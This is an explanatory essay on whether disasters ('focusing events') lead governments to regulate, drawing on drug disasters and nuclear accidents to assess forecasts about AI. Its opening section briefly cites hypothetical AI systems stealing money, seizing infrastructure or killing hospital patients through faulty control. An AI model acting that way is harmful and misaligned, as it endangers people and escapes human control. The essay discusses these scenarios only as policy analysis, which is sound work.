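# Disasters, focusing events and regulation: what the record says about how governments will respond to AI

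## What focusing events are and why AI forecasts rely on them

In many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system causes a serious accident and governments respond with regulation that prevents something worse. People who work on AI risk call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event short of global catastrophe that makes extreme future risk credible. Political scientists have studied the same sequence since the 1980s in older fields such as oil shipping, nuclear power and aviation. They use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws attention to a policy problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

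The forecast holds only if governments pass legally binding rules that reduce the danger and take effect before more dangerous systems arrive.

### Who relies on the claim and who rejects it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had said privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, because governments would then regulate. Russell gives a similar account in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, where the executive expects governments not to act until such a disaster happens. Russell does not name the executive, and the remark comes without a supporting argument, but it suggests that at least one company head plans on the assumption that a disaster would lead governments to regulate.

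The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He describes failures of rising severity, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, which people manage to contain. High-impact incidents would then prompt wider corrections that "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". But Carlsmith adds that the faster AI capabilities grow, the less time people have to learn from failures and act on them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists regulation after accidents among the things that could plausibly slow AI development, but notes that a country that slows down alone acts against its own competitive interests.

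Others think a disaster would not lead governments to regulate AI. Soares (2022) cites COVID-19 as evidence in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Few economic interests defend that research, whereas very large ones defend fast AI development, so Soares reasons that governments will also fail at the harder task of restricting AI. Readers who replied to the essay offered counterexamples: the September 11 attacks, the repairs made before the Year 2000 computer bug, the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and asteroid tracking. One reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain remembered the work as a success. Everyone in the exchange picked cases that suited their argument,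 and nobody counted what share of disasters of a given kind had led to rules.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a different objection in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and most of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. In Elmore's view, an event works as a warning only for people who already hold a picture of the danger that the event would confirm, who recognise it quickly, and who can see what to do next. This thought experiment cannot show how often such confusion happens, but it describes how an accident could fail as a warning even without hostile politicians or industry lobbying.

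A third objection is mathematical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which each competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster harms leader and follower equally, so the harm cancels out of the equation for the point where a competitor is indifferent between the two. Expecting a larger disaster therefore does not change the decision to deploy early, and under some beliefs about the rival, a warning shot speeds up the race. The result fails if the event changes the payoffs themselves, for example by leading to a law that forbids deployment or makes it expensive. The model thus gives a reason to doubt that competitors will slow down voluntarily, but leaves open whether governments will make them.

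Some researchers treat the matter as unsettled. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how a warning shot can lead to useful change and calls for historical case studies. *Preparing for a warning shot* observes that early writing on AI safety often assumed no meaningful warning would come. It argues that this assumption now looks weaker, but that few people are preparing for a warning. One reader told Elmore that public policy research already had a name for warning shots, "focusing events", and recommended a 1998 article by the political scientist Thomas Birkland.

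### Birkland's definition and the word "potential"

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon used the term loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly caught on, and things that happened to a policymaker personally. One such symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

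A researcher cannot easily count symbols or private experiences. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, therefore kept only events that happen at a definite time and place. The definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, reproduce in full, has four parts:

- the event is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future;
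- the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest;
- policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

The second part includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The fourth excludes problems that officials or companies knew about for some time before the public did. It also distinguishes focusing events from warning shots, as the AI debate uses the term. Elmore's best example of a warning shot is the release of ChatGPT, which was a product launch rather than an accident.

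Birkland calls any event that meets the definition a *potential* focusing event, whether or not anything followed from it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) explains that this is because nobody can tell how much attention an event will concentrate until its effects have played out. Birkland's own studies looked for those effects in the two years after an event.

The definition of "focusing event" determines which events count in the denominator of a base rate. Suppose a hypothetical country has 40 large chemical fires in 30 years and passes a new safety law after four of them. A researcher who lists the fires first and then looks for laws finds a response rate of 10%. Another who starts from the four laws finds that each followed a fire and may conclude that fires lead to laws. The second researcher has selected on the outcome by choosing cases because regulation followed.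 People who list famous disasters from memory tend to make the same mistake, because a new law helps make a disaster famous.

### How an event leads to a law

Kingdon's account explains why so many potential focusing events lead nowhere. It divides policymaking into three streams, which run largely independently of each other.

The first stream consists of problems. Officials learn of problems from statistics such as accident rates and from reports on how existing programmes perform, but these often fail to hold anyone's attention, and a disaster gets officials to focus on the problem. The second stream consists of proposals, which civil servants, academics and interest groups draft and revise for years, often with no particular event in mind. The third is politics: which party governs, what organised interests want, and how elected officials read the public mood.

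Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. A disaster mainly affects the first of these, the problem stream. It does not produce a bill or a majority to pass it, so a person or group, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to attach a proposal to the problem while attention lasts.

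Both sides know the window will close. Supporters of change present the event as proof that existing policy has failed and say their proposal would have prevented it. Opponents benefit from delay, which Birkland describes as moving the discussion from a period of alarm to one in which people notice what the remedy would cost.

The policy response to a disaster can draw heavily on ideas that predate it, as the American response to September 11 shows. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks. The political right had wanted many of its provisions on criminal law and intelligence gathering for years. The national commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004, after Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security. The attackers had exploited weaknesses in passenger screening and cockpit doors. Aviation security legislation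 addressed both, but it also included a range of older ideas, such as better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport staff.

So the event largely determined when Congress acted, and much of what Congress enacted came from earlier work. The same would presumably be true of an AI accident. The rules that followed would depend on which proposals people had already drafted, and might have little to do with the cause of the accident.

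The legislature's powers also narrow the choice. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, parents and underfunded schools. Congress eventually legislated on harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland attributes this to constitutional limits, because Congress cannot easily restrict entertainment and does not run schools.

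Kingdon thought that a single event is rarely enough without what he called an accompaniment, such as an existing sense that something is wrong or a second event soon after the first. In his interviews, transport specialists mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year. DeLeo and colleagues cite later research on disasters by Kristin O'Donovan that supports this view. It found that policy windows tended to open after experience had built up over several events rather than after one-off events.

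### Why fields differ

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. These disasters produced different politics even where the damage was similar.

Oil spills come closest to the pattern AI forecasters have in mind. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Environmental groups, trying to widen the conflict, testified before congressional committees much more often after the spill and named particular spills. Oil companies' representatives, trying to contain it, testified less often and spoke about spills in general, which kept the discussion away from pictures of oiled birds in Alaska.

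Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania produced less concrete legislative results than the oil spill. The accident left no visible damage, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already taken fixed positions, so the industry could testify readily and present the accident as proof that its safety systems worked.

Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, a 1998 university notice of Birkland's book, contrasts earthquakes with hurricanes. Scientists work on earthquake damage before it happens, so an earthquake gives them an occasion to press for measures they already favour. Hurricanes have meteorologists but, in Birkland's words, "no discernible advocacy coalition", so politicians are left to respond, and they mostly pay for clearing up. The notice also reports that an event that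 affects more people does not put more pressure on elected officials, contrary to a common assumption in the AI debate. If that holds for AI, an accident's size would be a poor guide to the regulation that follows.

Birkland (1998) reports in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the focusing events in the study changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. The events differed in whether groups organised around them and which way those groups pushed. A forecaster therefore has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate, and oil spills and hurricanes will give different base rates.

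### COVID-19 at the edge of the definition

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although commentators routinely called it one. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one area or community. American health officials also knew of it before most of the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019 and the first American case came on 20 January 2020, but heavy US news coverage did not begin until February and March.

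COVID-19 nonetheless took over the agenda. The study compared quarterly counts of entries in the Congressional Record, the published account of what members say in Congress, with case numbers for COVID-19 and five other categories of outbreak from 1995 to 2020. It reports that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with an increase of almost 70% in entries. The true figure is probably larger, because the study used a negative binomial regression, which normally models the logarithm of the count. On that reading, the published coefficient of 0.706 means that entries roughly doubled. Both figures are based on nine months of pandemic data.

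Congress also legislated quickly, enacting eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, took two days from introduction to signature. All eleven dealt with relief, testing, treatment or more flexible rules for existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. The study appeared in 2021, while the emergency continued, and its authors thought Congress would probably reform public health institutions later. In the period they covered, the legislative response was one of the strongest on record if relief counts, but there was no response if only prevention counts. Soares, who was looking for a ban on risky research, counted it as a failure.

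The case also shows that delay is hard to measure when an event, unlike a plane crash, has no clear starting date. The first law came 66 days after the Chinese report, 46 days after the first American case, and only a few weeks after most Americans had begun to pay attention.

### Five outcomes that people run together

The statement that a disaster "led to action" can mean at least five things, and each calls for different evidence.

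| Outcome | What a researcher can count |
|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, speeches, hearings |
| Bills | Proposals that legislators formally introduce |
| Enacted law | Statutes signed, rules adopted, binding orders issued |
| Enforced rules | Inspections, penalties, refused licences |
| Reduced risk | Fewer or less severe accidents than would otherwise have happened |

Policy scholars make a similar division. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats official attention to an issue, adoption of a policy and implementation as separate stages.

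The process can stop at any row of the table. School shootings in the United States repeatedly fill the news and the congressional record but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that on bitterly contested issues, each camp floods the debate with its own account of the cause to leave no room for the other's. Legislators can introduce a bill to show concern even when it has no prospect of passing. A law may direct new money to existing agencies without changing the policy that failed, so DeLeo and colleagues warn against treating new legislation as proof that a government has learned anything. Rules can also go unenforced.

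The last row is the hardest to establish, because accidents may become rarer for reasons unrelated to the law, such as better equipment. It also matters most to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Most historical counts draw the line at the third row and include only binding responses, meaning statutes, rules or orders with legal force. Hearings, inquiries and voluntary pledges do not qualify, so much of what follows an accident is not counted. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the AI incidents disclosed in autumn 2026 had brought disclosure demands and voluntary practices.

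### Four quantities to estimate

To test the claim about AI accidents against history, a forecaster needs four quantities from the record.

- Response rate: the share of qualifying events that a binding response follows within a stated time. The time limit is part of the figure, because almost any accident precedes some law if the count runs for twenty years.
- Lag: how long the response takes. The enactment lag runs from the event to the signing of a law or the adoption of a rule. The compliance lag runs from there until the regulated parties must in fact comply. A law passed quickly may still give companies years to adapt.
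- Direction and strength: whether the response addresses the danger that the event revealed, and how tightly it constrains the people who create that danger. Relief payments, a new reporting duty and a ban all have legal force, but they do very different things. Some responses may even loosen control.
- Durability: how long the rule stays in force and how long officials apply it. Rollback means later repeal, weakening or non-enforcement.

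A high response rate can accompany weak results on the other three. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all serious accidents bring a binding response within two years, half of those responses address the cause, and four-fifths of those last a decade. Each accident would then have a one-in-five chance of producing relevant and lasting rules, and the compliance lag would add to the two years.

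## Drug disasters and the laws of 1938 and 1962

The two best-known examples of regulation after a disaster come from American drug law. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 105 people, and within a year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked.

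Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note scholars now routinely say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, and elected officials respond to the outcry. The narrative competes with capture theory, in which industries shape regulation for their own benefit. Carpenter and Sin point out that the tragedy narrative covers events as different as a novel about meatpacking, a sudden gas leak and an epidemic of birth defects that took years to appear. They studied the 1938 act, which makes a good test because a bill had been before Congress for four years when the poisonings began, and its text before and after can be compared.

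### The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the law did not require such a test. Medical journals, however, had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

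Massengill began shipping the medicine in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying, and its laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. It assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine and, with state and local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the rest. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the death toll at 105.

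The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the episode to call for a new law and listed other medicines that had been injuring people. Dinitrophenol had killed some patients and blinded others, cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage, and thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned people. Some of these injuries were still occurring in 1937, and Congress had not passed a law in response to any of them. They built up more slowly than the Elixir deaths, so they may not qualify as focusing events, but the response rate for drug disasters in the 1930s depends on whether it includes them.

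### What the bill already contained

The 1906 food and drug law did not prohibit the sale of harmful drugs as such. In March 1933 officials at the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, began drafting a replacement with a few outside lawyers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June. Cavers, one of those lawyers, later wrote a history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, which describes five years of committee work in which industry groups and rival agencies fought over almost every section.

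The bill was stuck in Congress when the poisonings happened in the autumn of 1937, as most accounts say, but it had come close to passing before. The Senate approved one version in May 1935 and another in March 1937, and the House approved one in June 1936. The 1936 attempt failed because the two houses could not agree on whether advertising should be policed by the FDA or by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already regulated business practices. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The bill's supporters were mainly trying to stop Congress from passing a weak law.

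| Provision | Bill of June 1933 | Act of June 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as labelled | Yes | Yes |
| Control of cosmetics | Yes | Yes, except soap |
| Directions and warnings on drug labels | Directions required; warnings only if officials ordered them | Both required |
| Official quality grades for food | Several grades | One minimum standard |
| FDA control of advertising | Yes | No |
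| Safety review of new drugs before sale | No | Yes |

The last row shows the disaster's clearest contribution. Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs in the short congressional session at the end of 1937, and Congress later put a fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman into the main bill. That version required a manufacturer to send the Secretary of Agriculture its safety tests, the drug's composition, its production methods and the proposed labels. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If the Secretary did nothing for 60 days, the manufacturer could start selling the drug.

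Cavers admitted that the earlier versions of the bill, including the one he had helped write, might well not have prevented the poisonings. They would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the medicine after people had begun to die. The drafters had deliberately kept to the existing system, in which officials looked for violations once a product was on sale. Cavers believed licensing would protect consumers far better, but that Congress would not have accepted it and that the science might not be ready. Yet in May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's new-drug bill without debate. At least for new drugs, the poisonings made stronger control possible than the reformers had thought worth proposing.

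That section also applied from the day President Roosevelt signed the act, whereas most of the act took effect a year later.

The deaths had less effect on the rest of the bill. In March 1938, Congress settled the dispute over advertising in favour of the FTC, with weaker penalties than the reformers wanted. Apple growers, who objected to limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit, then obtained a clause on court review. It would have let any one of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, told Congress that his department would rather keep the 1906 law than accept the new one with that clause. The House still passed the bill with the clause on 1 June, and negotiators from the two houses later softened the clause. Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports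 of deaths.

### How officials used the deaths

The FDA's own history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers, who wrote within months of its passage, remembered very little public interest. By his count, the New York Times had put the bill on its front page once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Most newspapers and magazines ignored or opposed it, which Cavers blamed largely on fear of losing advertising. Five months after the act became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Mass pressure for this particular law seems unlikely, though people could have been horrified by the deaths without knowing that a bill existed.

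According to a former FDA employee's review in Asterisk, Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues instead that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law and shaped how people understood the tragedy. The review attributes the limited early press coverage to the race of the victims, whom it describes as mostly African American men, and reports that sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl. Its description of the victims is doubtful, because Ballentine reports that many were children with sore throats, and eight of the first nine deaths the FDA confirmed were of children.

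According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the Secretary of Agriculture's official report included a bereaved family's letter and photograph and presented the deaths as avoidable under a better law. Officials who had wanted more power for years now had a case that members of Congress could grasp at once.

In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter named the sulfanilamide tragedy as the biggest cause of the requirement that drugs be approved before sale. That agrees with the drafting history, in which the requirement appears only after the deaths. According to the review in Asterisk, the FDA had already wanted the power to approve drugs before 1937. If so, it had not managed to get that power into Copeland's bill.

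### Thalidomide in Europe and the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries, under the name Contergan in West Germany and Distaval in Britain, and advertised as completely safe. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities, often with shortened or missing limbs.

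The first warnings about thalidomide concerned tingling and coldness in the feet and hands. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, a British doctor whose patients had developed these symptoms after taking the drug for months. In 1961, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the Australian doctor William McBride reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, against a usual rate of 1.5%. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at a medical meeting, and a Sunday newspaper published it. Thalidomide came off the German and British markets in November 1961.

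Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, did not approve it because she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. Her authority came from the new-drug section of the 1938 act, so Ballentine credits the act with sparing the country a thalidomide disaster. But the act also allowed officials to exempt drugs that qualified experts were testing. American doctors gave thalidomide to patients as an experimental drug, and some American children had the same deformities. For the country as a whole, thalidomide was still closer to a near miss than a disaster.

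### The law of October 1962

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, two years before doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects. He chaired an antitrust subcommittee, and the hearings dealt mainly with high prices and weak competition. The resulting bill aimed to lower prices and increase government control of the industry, but it won too little support in the Senate, as *Orphans in the Market* describes.

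The news from Europe did not immediately change that. In July 1962, about eight months after thalidomide was taken off the German market, Morton Mintz of the Washington Post presented Kelsey as the heroine who had kept a bad drug out of the country. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Congress passed a heavily revised version of Kefauver's bill in early October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

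Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story, in what he calls "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". Thalidomide therefore fits poorly with the simultaneous discovery in Birkland's definition of a focusing event. In Washington the sudden event was a newspaper article, and supporters of the bill had chosen when it would appear. Treating the article simply as the cause of the law would miss that the pending bill was also a reason for the article.

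The best-known part of the 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective before it goes on sale. Thalidomide's manufacturer could probably have met that standard, since *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* describes the drug as a very effective sedative that also relieved nausea. The drug's danger was its side effects, and the FDA could already refuse a drug on safety grounds, as Kelsey had just done. The effectiveness requirement came out of Kefauver's inquiry, where witnesses had complained that patients were paying high prices for drugs that did little. It also changed practice less than it might seem. An article published by the Cato Institute notes that the FDA was already considering effectiveness before 1962, although the statute mentioned only safety.

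Other parts of the law addressed the thalidomide disaster more directly. Before 1962, companies could distribute unapproved drugs to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as experimental, which is how thalidomide reached American patients. The new law gave the FDA authority over such research. Kefauver had set out to make medicines cheaper, but most of the provisions on price competition were dropped from the bill, and the law made drugs more expensive to test.

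Critics of the FDA see both laws as overreactions. Hooper and Henderson argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that myths about the agency's part in the thalidomide story led it to obstruct many useful drugs for decades. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the safety rules of 1938 and the effectiveness rules of 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". But committees had worked on the bills for years, so "panic" describes them poorly. The word fits the new-drug section of the 1938 law better, since Congress added that section within months of the deaths, but the same section later kept thalidomide off the American market. The paper's point about animal testing is stronger. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so safety tests on those species could have missed the danger.

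### Slower responses in Britain and West Germany

West Germany had thousands of affected children and Britain had hundreds. If the amount of harm determined how fast governments act, both countries should have legislated before the United States.

West Germany had passed its first general medicines law in 1961, a few months before thalidomide was withdrawn. It required companies to register their products but not to prove that they were safe or effective. Parliament tightened the law in 1964. In January 1965 the European Economic Community, which included West Germany but not Britain, adopted a directive that required official authorisation before a medicine could be sold. West Germany did not pass an act demanding full proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976, and the act came into force in 1978. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, but companies submitted their products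 to it voluntarily. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory, and the licensing system started in 1971.

The American law came eleven months after the withdrawal of thalidomide in November 1961, the British act almost seven years after it, and the West German act of 1976 almost fifteen. If a binding response had to come within two years, only the United States would count as a success, but all three countries would if the limit were fifteen years.

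The most likely reason for the difference is that the United States already had a bill before Congress and an agency with 24 years' experience of reviewing new drugs. Britain had neither, and West Germany had only just finished legislating. A comparison of three countries cannot confirm this explanation, since they also differed in their party politics and health systems. But the order in which they responded is the reverse of what the number of victims would predict, which is consistent with Birkland's finding about the size of events.

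### Effects on timing and on content

A disaster can change when a law passes, what it contains, or both. In 1938 the disaster may have had only a modest effect on timing, because both houses had already passed versions of the bill and Cavers expected some law eventually. But FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) says it is hard to tell whether the bill would have passed at all without public support. The disaster had a large effect on the law's content, because the safety review became the basis of modern drug approval. In 1962 the disaster probably affected timing more than content. Kefauver's bill was failing before July, and the effectiveness requirement came from work that had started before anyone knew of the birth defects.

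Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that too much attention to a single harmful drug can hide the institutional history behind a reform. The same problem arises when writers apply these cases to AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced AI models, suggests that the United States may now be in a quiet period like the one before the Elixir disaster. But by 1937 a food and drug bill had been before Congress for four years and the Senate had passed it twice, although the public may have been quiet. An AI accident would be a close parallel only if a comparable AI bill were equally far along when the accident happened.

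## Nuclear accidents: domestic rules, halted reactors and treaties

Congress made the new American drug rules of 1938 and 1962, but after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a regulator wrote many of the new rules under powers it already had. Nuclear accidents also had effects besides new domestic rules. Utilities cancelled reactors, plant operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl disaster.

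### Three Mile Island: opinion and the House votes

On 28 March 1979 a water pump stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. As Csereklyei (2013) recounts in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and the control panel did not show the operators that it was open. Cooling water drained away, and about half of the core had melted by the time engineers found the valve. Nobody died, and very little radiation escaped. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) put the average dose for the two million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

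Public support for building more nuclear plants still fell, from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%, according to polls cited in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007). *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and its cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, and the company's early reassurances turned out to be wrong.

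The accident may explain less of the decline than people often assume. Aytbaev and colleagues report a fall from a record 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. If the two sets of polls are comparable, about half of that fall came before the accident.

The House of Representatives was less moved than the public. Kahn lists several votes on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors:

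| Proposal | Date | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Deny operating licences in states without an NRC-approved evacuation plan | 18 June 1979 | Rejected, 147 to 235 |
| Stop construction permits for new plants for six months | 29 November 1979 | Rejected, 135 to 254 |
| Make the NRC report which reactors met specific safety rules | 29 November 1979 | Adopted, 217 to 161 |
| Give the NRC another $5 million to train on-site inspectors | 1979 | Adopted, 350 to 10 |

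Members of Congress were willing to fund inspectors and ask for information, but not to delay a plant. The moratorium had the least support, although it would have changed very little. The NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits while it studied the accident, and at most eight plants were close to requesting one. The Carter administration opposed the moratorium.

All four votes were on amendments in one chamber, so even those that passed were not yet law. Kahn took most of the votes in the study from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that scores members on what it considers the key environmental votes. Its list left out the vote on money for inspectors, which almost nobody opposed. Leaving out such votes makes the House look more hostile to regulation than its full record would, though Kahn's statistical analysis of five disasters also found members less likely,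 on average, to support the related bills.

### New rules from the regulator and the industry

Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report criticised the NRC's handling of the accident. The commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence and that the NRC accredit training institutions for operators, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by NEI, the industry's trade association. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions.

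The NRC then changed its rules. Its action plan called for NRC staff to rewrite the emergency-planning regulations to make plant operators revise their plans and coordinate them with state and local officials. The House had rejected a measure on the same subject in June. The agency also required operators to notify it immediately of events at their plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* also lists changes in operator training, radiation protection and human factors engineering, which covers matters such as whether a control panel shows that a valve is open. The agency's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident had "the greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history".

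The NRC has an interest in describing its own reforms as sweeping, but its emergency-planning rules had legal force and addressed a weakness that the accident had exposed, so Three Mile Island counts as having produced a binding response. A researcher who looked only at the contested House votes would probably conclude that it had failed to produce one. The NRC could issue the rules because Congress had given it the power to do so before the accident. If an AI accident happens in a country where no agency can write binding rules for AI developers, the government will not be able to respond this way.

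Nuclear companies responded at about the same speed, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they funded themselves, within nine months of the accident. INPO set operating standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so that badly run plants would face pressure from the rest of the industry. Because INPO was voluntary, it does not count as a binding response.

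Official attitudes have since softened. The National (2026) reports that in 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced plans to restart it under a deal with Microsoft, which needed electricity for AI data centres. The Trump administration has also moved significant licensing authority from the NRC to the Department of Energy, according to Just Security.

### Did accidents stop reactor construction?

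People who want to avoid an AI disaster to protect the industry often cite nuclear power as a technology that accidents stopped. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide and says that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

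The commentary cites "statistical analysis" without naming the study. The source is probably Fuhrmann (2012), *Splitting Atoms*, which analysed plant construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and tested the effects of both accidents. Fuhrmann found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability that a country would build reactors, especially in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before. If the figures come from this study, the 72% is a fall in the likelihood of building reactors, although most readers of the commentary would take it as a fall in the number of reactors.

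Csereklyei studied a similar question in 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and got a different answer for Three Mile Island. The study measured how much new reactor capacity each country started building each year, controlling for its energy use and the capacity it had started the year before. Three Mile Island had a strong negative effect in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl did have a worldwide effect, and Csereklyei estimates that without it countries would have started 82% more capacity in an average affected year.

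That number needs correcting. The model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of -0.82 normally means a fall of about 56%, which implies that construction would have been more than twice as high without Chernobyl. When the model also includes a general downward trend over time, the estimated fall shrinks to about 42%.

Even the corrected numbers are uncertain. For each country, Csereklyei ran 30,504 versions of the model, covering every combination of durations for the effects of three accidents, and kept the one that best fitted the construction record instead of setting the durations in advance. This procedure tends to make an effect look larger and more certain than it is. It also produced some absurd results, such as a small Swiss accident in 1969 holding back Chinese construction until 2004, which Csereklyei dismisses as unlikely. The evidence supports the conclusion that Chernobyl reduced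 construction in many countries and that Three Mile Island did so mainly in the United States, but it does not support a precise percentage for either.

Construction was also falling before both accidents. The research institute DIW Berlin dates the decline in new plants to 1975, and Csereklyei sees a significant drop in construction starts from 1977. Electricity demand had weakened after the 1973 oil crisis, which left utilities with too much capacity. Inflation and high interest rates especially hurt nuclear plants, which cost a great deal to build before they earn anything. Some American projects cost ten times their budget. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before that accident.

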